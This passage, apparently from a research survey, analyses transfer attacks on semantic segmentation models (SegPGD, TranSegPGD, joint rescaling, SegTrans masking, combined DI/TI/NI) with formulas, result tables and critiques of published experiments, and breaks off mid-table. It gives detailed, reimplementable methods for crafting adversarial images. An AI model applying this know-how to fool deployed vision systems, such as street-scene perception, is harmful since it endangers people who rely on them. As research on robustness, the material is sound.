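In the five-pixel example, where the second and third pixels are cat, weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for shifts of −1, 0 and 1 give blurred "cat" labels of (0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0). If the model gives the second pixel a 98% probability of being cat, the derivative of the loss with respect to the cat score is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02 with the true label and 0.98 − 0.75 = +0.23 with the blurred one. The second derivative is more than ten times as large and has the wrong sign. A minority of wrong labels is enough to reverse the sign, because it depends only on whether the predicted probability is higher than the blurred label's value.

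Pixels further from any boundary than the largest shift keep their labels. With shifts of up to seven pixels, as in TI's usual kernel, labels can change across 26% of the area of a square object 100 pixels wide, and anywhere in an object less than 15 pixels wide.

TI as implemented avoids these problems because it computes a single gradient from the unshifted image and the original label map. Near a boundary, the blur lets one object's gradient influence the perturbation on its neighbour, but every term in the blurred gradient comes from a correctly labelled pixel, so none rewards a correct prediction. The TI procedure therefore needs no change for segmentation, though it does need another justification, as it already did for classifiers. Two of the alternatives carry over without involving the label map. One treats the kernel as a low-pass filter, and the other uses an objective in which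 only the perturbation shifts across a fixed image.

### Where real networks depart from equivariance

The result that shifts add nothing holds only for exact equivariance, and segmentation models break it in several ways.

Striding, in which a layer skips positions, is the easiest to work through. As an extreme case, take a network that uses only pixels 1, 3 and 5 of a six-pixel image, with the gradient

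$$(2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0).$$

After a one-pixel shift to the right, the same positions contain the content of pixels 6, 2 and 4. If the gradient has a similar size there, shifting it back gives (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2), and averaging the two gradients gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Averaging over shifts has removed the stripes, which came from the surrogate's sampling grid. This could matter for transfer, because an attack with the original gradient would leave pixels 2, 4 and 6 unchanged and so have no effect on a target that sampled only those pixels.

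Blurring the original gradient with TI's kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), wrapping around at the ends, also gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). So for patterns tied to the grid, TI gets the same result as real shifts but needs only a convolution. Filters in real networks overlap, so their gradients are uneven rather than striped with zeros, and the benefit would be smaller than in this example.

An attack that averages over real shifts gains most from offsets smaller than the network's total stride, which is the product of its layers' strides. If the total stride is eight, a shift of eight pixels puts the content back in the same position relative to the grid and changes little except at the edges. PSPNet and DeepLab usually have a smaller total stride than the classifier they were built from, because they use dilated convolution, so they have fewer distinct offsets.

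Convolutional networks also pad their feature maps with zeros at every layer, so the same filter receives different input near the border than in the middle. PSPNet's pooling regions are fixed, so a shift moves content from one region into another. Vision transformers usually add a position code to each patch, which lets the network's response depend directly on where something is.

Rahman and colleagues measured departures from equivariance on PASCAL VOC, though for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and not for shifts. They compared the model's prediction on the rotated image with the rotated prediction on the original. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The networks were a ViT, DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without labels) and SegFormer (a transformer designed for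 segmentation):

| Network | KL divergence | mIoU, original images | mIoU, rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.12 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| DINOv2 | 0.04 | 89.6 | 88.1 |
| SegFormer | 0.11 | 65.3 | 61.2 |

ViT, SegFormer and DINOv2 all depart from equivariance, by different amounts. Constraining the weights to favour equivariance reduced the divergence only slightly, to 0.11 for both ViT and SegFormer and just under 0.04 for DINOv2, and raised mIoU on rotated images for all three. These figures are a poor guide to how models respond to shifts, because random crops during training expose a model to many positions, whereas rotated scenes are less common. The three networks also differ from the convolutional models used in most transfer experiments.

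The weight constraint generalises an earlier technique that makes convolutional networks less sensitive to shifts by blurring feature maps before a strided layer subsamples them. The sampling-grid account could be tested on surrogates with this blurring built in. If shift averaging or TI helps by removing grid patterns, it should help less with these surrogates.

### Pixels that are already wrong

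Summing the loss over pixels creates a problem even when the labels are perfectly aligned. An attack on a classifier has succeeded on an image once it fools the model, but a segmentation attack may have fooled only half the pixels, and those pixels have the larger gradients. In the table of derivatives, a dog pixel that the surrogate already misclassifies as sofa has a total of 1.98, compared with 0.04 for one that it still classifies correctly with 98% confidence. Increasing the loss at the misclassified pixel does not lower the surrogate's mIoU any further.

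In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed that misclassified pixels made up most of the loss during their attacks, and they cite this as the reason PGD needs so many iterations on segmentation models. PGD lowered the score of a PSPNet trained on PASCAL VOC from 76.6% on clean images to 5.2% after 10 iterations, 3.6% after 40 and 3.4% after 100. The misclassified pixels' share of the loss somewhat overstates their influence on the gradient. Lowering the correct class's probability from 2% to one in a million multiplies a pixel's loss by 3.5, but the derivative with respect to that class's logit only changes from −0.98 to almost −1.

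SegPGD splits the pixels into those that the surrogate still classifies correctly, $P^T$, and those that it gets wrong, $P^F$, and gives the two groups different weights:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW} \sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW} \sum_{k \in P^F} L_k .$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, both groups count equally and the update is the same as PGD's. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss ignores every pixel that is already wrong, much as DAG does. That seems efficient, but pixels that drop out of the loss can return to the correct class a few iterations later, when steps aimed at other pixels disturb them. A constant value between 0 and 0.5 has the same weakness in a milder form. SegPGD therefore raises the weight over the $T$ iterations:

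$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

In a ten-iteration attack, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and ends at 0.45. The early steps focus on pixels the model still classifies correctly, and the later ones also work to keep misclassified pixels wrong. Exponential and logarithmic schedules worked about as well as this linear one. In a single-step attack, the formula gives $\lambda = 0$, which is harmless because there is no later step to undo the result.

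The paper supports this with what it calls a convergence analysis. Pixels that the model misclassifies on the clean image will mostly stay wrong after a small step, so a step that ignores them should fool more of the others. This argument is plausible for the first iteration but doesn't prove the claim for the whole attack. The measured curves support the claim, since SegPGD left the attacked model with a lower mIoU than PGD did at 20, 40 and 100 iterations.

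SegPGD's weighting formula also reduces the influence of stale labels, as a side effect. If the surrogate correctly recognises a dog where the unmoved label map has background, SegPGD treats the pixel as misclassified. It ignores the pixel in the first iteration and gives it a reduced weight for some time after. An attack that combined DI, a fixed label map and SegPGD would therefore suppress much of the harmful gradient in the early iterations, when correct predictions are most common.

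### Does reweighting help transfer?

Faster success on the surrogate does not necessarily help on a target, and two groups have reported opposite results for SegPGD. *TranSegPGD* compared it with PGD at 20 iterations and a budget of 8/255. SegPGD lowered the surrogate's mIoU by about two points more than PGD in most cases. It also transferred better between ResNet50 and ResNet101 backbones, in both directions, but only by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

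In ten-iteration experiments by He and colleagues, SegPGD transferred worse than PGD in all twelve pairs. For example, when the attacks were transferred from a DeepLabv3 with ResNet50 to a DeepLabv3+ with ResNet101 on PASCAL VOC, the target's mIoU was 56.6% under SegPGD and 42.3% under PGD. But these results are weak evidence about SegPGD as published, because the implementation seems to have been different. One reason to suspect this is that SegPGD was also weaker than PGD on every surrogate, which contradicts both other papers. Another is that He and colleagues attribute SegPGD's levelling off to a falling number of misclassified pixels, although a successful attack increases that number.

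Ignoring pixels that are already misclassified may not help transfer. As with DAG, once a pixel drops out of the loss, the attack stops building up a margin that could carry over to the target model. The imbalance that slows PGD in a white-box test might therefore be partly useful in a transfer attack.

*TranSegPGD* acts on a similar idea. Its first stage uses SegPGD's weighted loss to fool as many pixels as possible. Its second stage measures how far the surrogate's probabilities at each pixel have moved from their values on the clean image:

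$$D_i = \sum_c p^{adv}_{i,c} \log \frac{p^{adv}_{i,c}}{p^{clean}_{i,c}} .$$

This is again the KL divergence, here between two predictions for the same pixel. Pixels with a divergence above the image's average form a "high-transferability" group with weight $1-\beta$, and the rest receive $\beta$. The pixel in the earlier table whose prediction changed from dog to sofa has a divergence of 4.4. If its probabilities had only changed to 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for each of the others, the divergence would be 0.9. The second stage therefore gives most weight to pixels whose predictions have already changed a lot, many of which SegPGD would give less weight.

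Some studies of classification found that adversarial images further from the distribution of clean images transfer better. *TranSegPGD* applies this to individual pixels by analogy, measuring distance by how much the surrogate's own prediction changes. A large change may reflect a weakness that only the surrogate has, so calling these pixels "high-transferability" is a hypothesis.

Its results on PASCAL VOC with a PSPNet-ResNet50 surrogate separate the two stages (mIoU under attack):

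| Attack | Surrogate | PSPNet-ResNet101 | DeepLabv3-ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.60 | 36.91 | 38.59 |
| First stage only | 2.80 | 36.38 | 38.03 |
| Second stage only | 3.93 | 36.15 | 37.22 |
| Both stages | 1.55 | 34.57 | 36.74 |

The first stage is more effective on the surrogate and the second is more effective on the targets, as intended, but they differ little on the targets. Across all eight surrogate-target pairs with different backbones, the full method lowers the target's mIoU by 1.3 to 3.3 points more than PGD. Some of this improvement may come from a varying step size, which the paper lists as a separate contribution and whose effect this comparison does not isolate.

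Adding the method to MI with the same surrogate lowered the mIoU of the two ResNet101 targets by another 3.3 and 4.0 points. The additional drop was 1.0 points on SegFormer and 0.8 on Segmenter, another segmentation transformer, and both stayed above 42%. Reweighting pixels helps fairly consistently, but it leaves most of the gap between surrogate and target.

The printed algorithm and the text differ on when the attack changes stages, which matters for anyone reimplementing it. The algorithm stays in the first stage as long as any pixel is misclassified. Models misclassify some pixels even on clean images, so an attack that followed this rule literally would almost never reach the second stage. The text implies that the attack switches once every pixel is misclassified, which is also rare.

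### Which reasons for augmentation carry over

The argument that a transformed surrogate acts as a new model carries over best from classification to segmentation. The segmentation loss is an average of classification losses, each for one pixel in its surroundings. If each label moves with the image content, a perturbation that fools many transformed versions of the surrogate at a pixel is as good a candidate for transfer as it would be on a classifier.

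With per-pixel labels, the premise of loss preservation becomes that the loss on clean images should stay nearly unchanged when the image and its label map are transformed together. How well this holds depends on training. He and colleagues trained their PASCAL VOC models on images randomly rescaled to between half and twice their size, so a 10% resize is well within the training range. Their Cityscapes training used crops, flips and colour changes but no random rescaling, so the same resize may raise the clean loss more for those models.

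Shared backbones are another reason to expect DI and TI to carry over to dense prediction. The gradient with respect to the image passes through the same kind of feature extractor as in the classifiers on which DI and TI succeeded, regardless of the prediction head. FSPGD's success is consistent with the idea that much of what transfers lies in intermediate features, though it doesn't show that augmentation helps there.

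If Gu and colleagues are right that attacks transfer poorly because segmentation models combine scales differently, the case for varying scale may be even stronger than in classification. Shifts are less promising because the equivariant part of the network contributes nothing new, so any benefit has to come from strides, borders and positional encodings.

When every pixel has a label, an augmentation must preserve more of the image's meaning. A classifier can recognize an object from part of it, but a segmentation model must locate every boundary and uses the surroundings to classify each pixel. Rearranging blocks of a street scene together with their labels keeps every label correct, but it creates false boundaries at the cuts and separates cars from the road beneath them. Resizing the whole scene preserves the arrangement of objects.

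## Augmentations designed for segmentation: joint rescaling and region masking

Two augmentations are designed specifically to improve transfer between segmentation models. Joint rescaling (2021) resizes the image and its label map together. Region masking (2025) blacks out all but a few small patches of the image. The two methods are based on different explanations of why perturbations fail on other models, and the only direct comparison between them is hard to interpret.

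### Rescaling the image with its labels

At each iteration, Gu and colleagues draw a ratio $r$ uniformly from $[1-\lambda,\, 1+\lambda]$, resize the image and its label map by that ratio, and compute the loss at the new size:

$$L = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i=1}^{HW} CE\big(f(\psi_r(x^{adv}))_i,\; \psi_r(Y)_i\big).$$

Here $\psi_r$ is the resizing operation, and $H$ and $W$ are the dimensions after resizing. As in DI, the attack backpropagates the gradient through $\psi_r$ to the original pixels. It then takes a BIM step without momentum.

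With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used in all the main experiments, an image 513 pixels wide is rescaled to a width between 257 and 770 pixels, a far wider range than DI's 10%. Unlike DI, joint rescaling always transforms the image and adds no padding, so every pixel in the loss has a real label. The number of pixels grows with $r^2$, which averages $1 + \lambda^2/3$, or 1.08, so an iteration takes about 8% more computation on average than one at a fixed size.

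Gu and colleagues chose resizing because they blame poor transfer on differences in how models combine scales through dilation and pooling. Resizing could imitate a difference in dilation. For example, a filter with three weights in a row and a dilation of 2 reads pixels 1, 3 and 5. If we halve the image by keeping every other pixel, an undilated filter reads the same three pixels. Resizing by $r$ is therefore roughly like multiplying the surrogate's dilation by $1/r$, so ratios from 0.5 to 1.5 cover dilations from twice the surrogate's down to two thirds of it. A perturbation that works at all these sizes should depend less on the surrogate's own dilation rates.

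The equivalence is only rough because resizing changes the input to every layer, whereas PSPNet and DeepLab use dilation only in their deeper layers. The argument is also weaker for pyramid pooling, because PSPNet normally divides its feature map into a fixed number of regions whatever the image size. Rescaling therefore changes the features that PSPNet pools but not the share of the scene that each region covers.

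### What joint rescaling achieved

Joint rescaling lowered the mIoU of every model that Gu and colleagues attacked, on both datasets. These are some of the results for transfer to a different backbone (mIoU under attack):

| Surrogate → target | VOC, fixed size | VOC, joint rescaling | Cityscapes, fixed size | Cityscapes, joint rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-VGG → PSPNet-ResNet50 | 29.79 | 12.21 | 17.95 | 3.72 |
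| FCN-VGG → DeepLabv3-ResNet101 | 41.19 | 23.70 | 22.60 | 7.75 |
| PSPNet-ResNet50 → FCN-VGG | 44.17 | 19.95 | 24.10 | 10.49 |
| PSPNet-ResNet50 → PSPNet-ResNet101 | 37.06 | 16.10 | 24.18 | 8.04 |
| DeepLabv3-ResNet50 → FCN-VGG | 26.19 | 19.63 | 21.78 | 10.61 |
| DeepLabv3-ResNet50 → DeepLabv3-ResNet101 | 22.58 | 13.64 | 22.23 | 7.11 |

The two FCN rows are the cleanest comparison because both attacks ran for 1,000 iterations and differed only in the rescaling. For the ResNet surrogates, the fixed-size attack stopped at its best point, the fifth iteration, while joint rescaling ran for 1,000, so the difference in those rows reflects both the rescaling and a much longer run.

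Rescaling makes the longer run useful because it removes the overfitting seen with ResNet surrogates. Transfer kept improving up to 10,000 iterations on both ResNet and VGG, so an attacker no longer needs the target's scores to decide when to stop. Transfer was already good after 200 iterations, and Gu and colleagues suspect that adapting the step size would further reduce the number of iterations needed. That seems plausible, since each step is a third of the perturbation budget and a step computed at one image size can undo much of what the previous step did at another.

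In a separate test, they varied $\lambda$ while attacking FCN-VGG with perturbations from PSPNet-ResNet50. A value of 0.1, close to DI's resizing range, already helped a great deal. Larger values helped more until about 0.5, and then the curve flattened. They tuned $\lambda$ on a model that is also a target in the main results, but the flat curve suggests the exact value matters little.

Joint rescaling also removed most of the attack's sensitivity to image size within a single network. When FCN-VGG processed the perturbed images at half size, its mIoU was 50.74% without joint rescaling and 10.40% with it. For PSPNet-ResNet50, joint rescaling reduced mIoU from 64.0% to 21.85% at half size and from 56.11% to 2.91% at three-quarters size. Both sizes are within the range the attack optimised for, but half size is at the edge, where few of the random ratios fall. A size outside the range, such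 as 40%, would be a stricter test.

### Is it really about dilation and pooling?

Joint rescaling probably helps with differences between networks in general, not mainly with differences between heads. With PSPNet-ResNet50 as the surrogate on VOC, one target, DeepLabv3-ResNet50, had the same backbone and differed only in its head. Rescaling removed 61% of the mIoU this target retained under the fixed-size attack, and 52% to 58% for the four targets with other backbones. The gap should be larger if rescaling mainly made up for differences between heads.

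One possible explanation is the low-pass effect described for TI. Shrinking an image blurs fine patterns, so a perturbation optimised to remain effective after shrinking should contain coarser patterns than an ordinary one. This is our own suggestion, and comparing the frequency content of perturbations made with and without rescaling would test it. An attack that only enlarged the image would also be a useful control, because enlargement preserves fine patterns.

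### Moving the labels, with other transformations

Joint rescaling changes two things at once, since it resizes the image and also moves the labels. An experiment by Liang and Pun isolates the second. They ran four transformation attacks from the classification literature on segmentation models, first with a fixed label map and then with one that moves with the image. The surrogate was a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet50 backbone, the budget was 10/255, and each attack ran for ten iterations with momentum. Averaging their Cityscapes results over the eight other models, six convolutional and two transformers, gives the following mIoU:

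| Attack | Transformation | Fixed labels | Moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | resizing | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| SIA | a different transformation for each block | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| I-C | noise, block shuffling and resizing | 30.8 | 15.0 |
| BSR | block shuffling and rotation | 40.1 | 10.9 |

Without any attack, the eight targets average 65.9%. SegPGD, which doesn't transform the image, brought them down to 35.6%, so BSR with fixed labels was less effective than using no transformation. BSR with fixed labels also left the surrogate at 38.62%, compared with 3.90% when the labels moved. DEM gained least from moving the labels because resizing displaces content much less than shuffling does. DEM again gained least on Kvasir-SEG, a medical image dataset for polyp segmentation. With a U-Net surrogate, moving the labels lowered the average mIoU by 1.3 points for DEM and by 33.2 for BSR.

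Misaligned labels are therefore a serious problem for strong spatial transformations but a minor one for resizing. So most of joint rescaling's benefit probably comes from the change of size itself, although Gu and colleagues did not test this by running their attack with misaligned labels.

I-C is usually the strongest of the four attacks on classifiers, but here it was the weakest even with aligned labels, and BSR was the second weakest. Liang and Pun leave the reason open, but a likely one is that both attacks shuffle blocks, which disrupts the arrangement of objects. Joint rescaling had already succeeded on tasks with spatial labels in 2021, but Liang and Pun describe their work as the first to apply such attacks successfully to these tasks and do not compare with it.

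Their attacks had almost converged after ten iterations and improved only marginally up to 50, whereas joint rescaling needed a few hundred. Momentum and using several transformed copies per iteration both average over transformations, which would explain the faster convergence.

### Hiding most of the image

Song and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the way segmentation models use context. These models label a bicycle more accurately when somebody is riding it, because the rider is evidence for the bicycle. They call this dependence "tight coupling" and argue that it makes attacks less effective, since a model can still infer the right label for a motorcycle from its rider after a perturbation has spoiled the motorcycle's own features. Their attack, SegTrans, therefore hides most of the context while it computes the perturbation.

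This argument has a gap, because an ordinary attack also perturbs the rider and the road. It makes more sense as a claim about the surrogate. When the whole scene is visible, the attack can make the surrogate misclassify a motorcycle pixel by combining many small effects from distant parts of the image. Those effects may not add up the same way in a target model that combines distant regions differently. When the surrogate receives only isolated patches, most of the effect has to come from nearby perturbation.

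Each iteration works as follows:

1. Divide the image into $N = 16$ equal cells.
2. Choose a random rectangle inside each cell.
3. Build a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the rectangles and 0 elsewhere, and multiply the image by it, so that everything outside the rectangles turns black.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $T = 5$ masked copies.
5. Add up the losses of the copies and update the perturbation $\delta$ to increase the sum.

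In symbols, the attack maximises

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{T} CE\big(f((x + \delta) \odot m_j),\, Y\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. (The paper prints this sum with a minus sign, so a reimplementation has to minimise the printed version.) The rectangles change at every iteration. The finished perturbation covers the whole image, and the target sees that image unmasked.

The description is unclear on two points that affect reimplementation. The equations use rectangles with random sides up to the full size of a cell, but the listed settings use squares with 32-pixel sides. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, 16 such squares cover 6% of the area, whereas rectangles with uniformly random sides would cover about 25% on average. The printed algorithm also updates the perturbation after every masked copy, while the summed loss implies one update per iteration. Over ten iterations, the algorithm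 as printed would make 50 updates instead of 10.

With 32-pixel squares, a 512-pixel image and ten iterations, the attack uses 50 masks, each of which leaves a given pixel visible with a probability of about 1/16. The average pixel is visible under about three of the masks, and roughly 4% of pixels are never visible.

Song and colleagues varied these settings with DeepLabv3+ on ResNet101 as the target. The attack performed best with 16 cells and with squares 32 pixels wide. It performed worse with larger squares, which they attribute to redundant content in the masks. The effect of the number of cells is harder to interpret because, with squares of a fixed size, adding cells also makes more of the image visible. Increasing the number of copies from five to ten changed the mIoU by less than one point.

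### What the black pixels contribute

Masking moves no content, so the label map stays aligned. But the loss as printed still includes every pixel that the mask blacks out, with its original label. In the 512-pixel example, those pixels make up 94% of the loss terms.

The chain rule gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\delta L = \sum_{j=1}^{T} m_j \odot \nabla_z\, CE(f(z), Y)\big|_{z = (x+\delta) \odot m_j}.$$

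The factor $m_j$ sets the gradient to zero at black pixels, so a masked copy never changes the perturbation there. The loss at a black position still influences how nearby visible pixels change, because the model's prediction at that position depends on them.

This influence could help or hurt the attack. Suppose a model trained on PASCAL VOC labels empty black areas as background. Where the true label is also background, raising the loss means changing the visible patches so that the model predicts objects in the masked areas beside them. Such a perturbation attacks the model's use of context and might also spread errors on the unmasked image. Where the true label is dog, the surrogate is already wrong, and wrong pixels have the largest gradients, as the softmax derivatives showed. These gradients could outweigh those of the visible pixels, whose predictions the attack should be changing.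 Restricting the loss to visible pixels would show which effect dominates, but none of the reported ablations does this.

Song and colleagues tested whether black areas alone explain the attack's success. They replaced the masked copies with a completely black image and kept the rest of the procedure. The resulting perturbation lowered mIoU by 2.76 points, about as much as random Gaussian noise (2.53 points), so black input alone does not explain the attack's success. The control does not test the effect of black positions in a partly visible image, though, because a black image has no visible pixels for the loss to act on. If the mask is zero everywhere, the gradient above is zero and the perturbation never changes. The 2.76 points must therefore come from a slightly different procedure, perhaps one that takes the gradient at the black image.

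Masking also violates a premise of model augmentation, that a transformation should leave the loss on clean images nearly unchanged, because no model can label a street scene well from 6% of its pixels. The attack transfers anyway, so the surrogate evidently doesn't have to segment the transformed images well.

### Evidence for the context argument

To test the role of context, Song and colleagues removed the background around the objects and repeated the attack. On both datasets, the attack succeeded more often without the background at every stage they plotted. They conclude that context had made the objects harder to attack.

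An equally plausible explanation is that an object on a black background looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model may be less sure of its label and easier to fool. A better control would perturb only the object and compare results on its original background, an unrelated natural background, and no background. If context helps the model label the perturbed object correctly, accuracy on the object should be highest with the original background, and the unrelated background should help little even though the image looks natural.

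In Liang and Pun's results, the two attacks that shuffle blocks, BSR and I-C, transferred worse than the two that don't, even though shuffling also disrupts context. This suggests that disrupting context isn't enough to improve transfer, and that masking may help for another reason. The comparison is loose, however, because BSR and I-C also rotate blocks or add noise.

Park and colleagues propose a different account of how regions interact. They observed that segmentation models give separate objects of the same class, such as two cars on a street, nearly identical features. An attack then produces much the same perturbation on every car, and this lack of variety makes the attack less likely to work on another model. Their attack, FSPGD, finds pairs of positions with very similar features in the clean image and pushes the features in each pair apart. This term dominates the loss in early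 iterations, and a second term, which moves features away from their clean values, dominates in later ones. They report that combining the two terms works better than using either alone.

Their explanation concerns objects of the same class, whereas Song's rider and bicycle belong to different classes. Masking hides most of the other cars and most of the riders, so it could help under either explanation, and its success doesn't show which one is right.

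### How well masking transfers

Across 288 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, including those where the surrogate and target are the same model, SegTrans lowered mIoU by more than 50 points on average. Even with masking, the attack transfers less well between different backbones, which contradicts Song and colleagues' claim that the choice of surrogate has little impact. PSPNet with ResNet101 scores 77.97% on clean VOC images. Perturbations from an FCN lowered that score by 35.37 points when the FCN was built on MobileNet, by 64.07 on ResNet50 and by 76.92 on ResNet101.

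The comparison with other attacks used surrogates with ResNet50 backbones against DeepLabv3+ with ResNet101, and surrogates with MobileNet backbones against PSPNet with ResNet50. The table shows the drop in mIoU, in points, with FCN as the surrogate. The last column gives the root-mean-square change in grey levels, calculated from the PSNR on VOC, where the maximum permitted change is eight.

| Attack | DeepLabv3+, VOC | DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | PSPNet, VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes | PSNR | Change |
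|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.93 | 44.36 | 23.72 | 18.66 | 37.65 dB | 3.3 |
| Joint rescaling | 40.13 | 49.92 | 34.98 | 30.76 | 37.88 dB | 3.3 |
| A-FGSM | 40.13 | 54.24 | 36.92 | 35.21 | 31.99 dB | 6.4 |
| MI | 51.10 | 50.51 | 37.06 | 33.70 | 32.22 dB | 6.2 |
| EBAD | 49.91 | 53.87 | 38.73 | 38.33 | 37.70 dB | 3.3 |
| Masking (SegTrans) | 62.60 | 60.59 | 43.14 | 49.53 | 30.58 dB | 7.5 |

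(A-FGSM weights the loss by the surrogate's uncertainty. EBAD uses several surrogates at once.)

Masking causes the largest drop in every column, and it also beat the others with every other surrogate in the comparison. Several features of the experiment exaggerate its lead.

SegTrans's PSNR is within about half a decibel of the lowest value the perturbation budget allows, so the attack changes nearly every pixel by almost the full eight levels, more than twice as much as PGD on average. A pixel changes only when a rectangle covers it, so later steps have few chances to reverse earlier ones. This may explain how the attack uses nearly the whole budget without momentum.

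Song and colleagues also tested smaller budgets, which allows a rough correction for perturbation size. At $\epsilon = 4/255$, masking still lowered the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ on VOC by more than 48 points, averaged over three surrogates. Its root-mean-square change cannot exceed four levels at that budget, which is close to PGD's 3.3 at $8/255$. With the same surrogates at $8/255$, PGD lowered mIoU by an average of 37.7 points and masking by 60.7. Roughly matching the perturbation sizes therefore cuts masking's lead from 23 points to about 11. Momentum lowered mIoU by an average of 50.2 points, but with a root-mean-square change of 6.2 levels. Masking's advantage therefore seems to come from better perturbation directions as well as larger perturbations.

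Joint rescaling and A-FGSM have the same value in the first column, 40.13, and also match to two decimals for the two other surrogates with that target and dataset, at 40.10 and 39.45. One of the rows is probably a copying error. A-FGSM's values look more out of place, because in the remaining nine comparisons it beats joint rescaling by 1.9 to 7.9 points and roughly matches MI. But joint rescaling's values are also unusual, since it trails MI by about ten points here and by 0.6 to 5.3 elsewhere. The 40.13 figure is therefore weak evidence. Without the three suspect comparisons, joint rescaling beats PGD by 8.8 points on average, and masking beats joint rescaling by 12.5.

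Song and colleagues used the same attack parameters for all methods, with ten iterations as the default. Their timings indicate that joint rescaling also ran for ten iterations, since it processed 2.28 VOC images per second, compared with 2.36 for PGD, and would have been about a hundred times slower at 1,000 iterations. It therefore sampled about ten sizes per image, whereas Gu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 iterations and described transfer as good after 200. SegTrans computed five gradients per iteration.

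The paper also lists joint rescaling among attacks designed for classifiers, although Gu and colleagues designed it for segmentation. The reimplementation may therefore not have resized the label map properly.

The timings don't quite support the claim that masking adds no computational overhead, either. According to the text, SegTrans runs within 6% of PGD's speed, but its measured rates of 1.93 images per second on VOC and 2.19 on Cityscapes are 18% and 23% lower than PGD's. These rates are still surprisingly fast for an attack that computes five times as many gradients, which processing the copies in parallel could explain.

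Despite its problems, the comparison provides some independent support for joint rescaling. Even in a short run, joint rescaling beat PGD with every surrogate and target. Its perturbations were no larger than PGD's, so its advantage can't come from using more of the perturbation budget, as part of masking's advantage does.

### Evidence from 2026 and a fairer test

Nobody appears to have independently replicated the masking results. Two attack papers from 2026 leave both methods out of their comparisons. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* compares against PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* compares against PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD, NI, MI and EBAD.

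The second of these papers also shows how much the choice of target models matters. On Cityscapes, plain PGD from an FCN already cut DeepLabv3-ResNet50 from 79.09% to 3.52% and DeepLabv3-ResNet101 from 80.20% to 8.09%, so any augmentation could add little. The paper's own attack reached 2.81% and 5.30%. Two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, kept 33.96% and 42.09% under PGD and would show the differences between methods more clearly.

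A fair test of joint rescaling against masking would use the same surrogates, targets and images, and would either add momentum to both or to neither. It would also hold two quantities fixed that Song and colleagues let vary:

- **The number of gradients.** Joint rescaling could use five random sizes per iteration, to match the five masks. Since it improves with long runs and masking levels off early, the test should report several totals, for instance 50, 200 and 1,000.
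- **The actual size of the perturbation.** One simple method is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ at the end, in whichever direction the attack had moved it. All attacks then have almost the same PSNR.

Each method's settings should be chosen using a validation model that is not among the targets, since both papers chose theirs using the target models' scores.

The test should include the two methods together, which is easy because a masked image can be resized along with its labels. If scale and context are separate obstacles to transfer, the gains should largely add up. If both methods work mainly by making the gradient less specific to the surrogate, combining them should do little better than the stronger one alone. The combination need not add much computation. He and Zhang (*IGME*, 2026) chain several attack components so that they share a single gradient computation on one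 surrogate. They then average the direction along a path of images to keep the chained updates stable, and report transfer competitive with other single-surrogate attacks on VOC and Cityscapes.

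## Resizing, smoothing and momentum tested together on segmentation models

An earlier attack by He and colleagues (2023) combines DI, TI and NI to generate each perturbation from a single surrogate model. They tested the techniques together and separately to see whether methods from image classification also help perturbations transfer between segmentation models. They call the combination an "ensemble attack", though that term usually refers to combining several surrogate models.

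### The combined update

The attack accumulates a smoothed gradient, computed on a transformed image at the look-ahead point:

$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t, \qquad d_t = W * \nabla_{x^{nes}_t} L\big(f(T_t(x^{nes}_t)),\, Y\big),$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

Here $T_t$ is DI's random resizing and padding, and $W$ is TI's Gaussian kernel. Each iteration runs in this order:

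1. Move from the current image along the accumulated direction to the look-ahead point.
2. With probability $p$, resize and pad the image at that point.
3. Compute the loss and backpropagate through the transformation to the pixels of the look-ahead image.
4. Blur the gradient with the kernel.
5. Divide the result by its L1 norm and add it to the running sum.
6. Move the current image, not the look-ahead image, one signed step and clip it.

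Backpropagation undoes the resize before the blur, so the kernel covers the same number of original pixels whatever size DI picks. The blur shrinks a fine-grained gradient more than a smooth one, but normalising afterwards gives every iteration the same total weight in the running sum.

Each iteration computes one gradient, as in PGD, so extra gradient computations cannot explain any advantage over PGD. The formula keeps the label map fixed while the image moves. Rescaling the image and label map together avoids this mistake.

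The formula also divides by the L1 norm, which makes the look-ahead negligible and NI nearly identical to MI. The two also seem to perform similarly on segmentation models. With a PSPNet-ResNet50 surrogate in *TranSegPGD*, the mIoU under MI and NI differed by at most 0.5 points across seven models on VOC and 1.2 points across six models on Cityscapes. He and colleagues credit Nesterov's method for NI's success but did not run MI, so their NI results are best read as results for momentum in general.

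The paper gives the budget (8/255) and the number of iterations (ten), but not the step size, decay factor, kernel width, or DI's probability and size range, so anyone reimplementing the attack has to guess them.

### Twelve transfers between different models

On each dataset, He and colleagues trained three models and used each as the surrogate for attacking the other two. Both groups of models include a DeepLabv3 on ResNet50 and a DeepLabv3+ on ResNet101. The third model is an FCN on VGG16 for VOC and a DeepLabv3+ on MobileNetV2 for Cityscapes. The backbone changes in all twelve transfers and the head changes in ten, so the experiment can't show which change hinders transfer more.

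The table lists each model by its backbone and gives the target's mIoU in percent. The paper does not report the clean scores, but they can be calculated from its mIoU values and success rates.

| Surrogate → target | Clean | PGD | TI | DI | NI | Combined |
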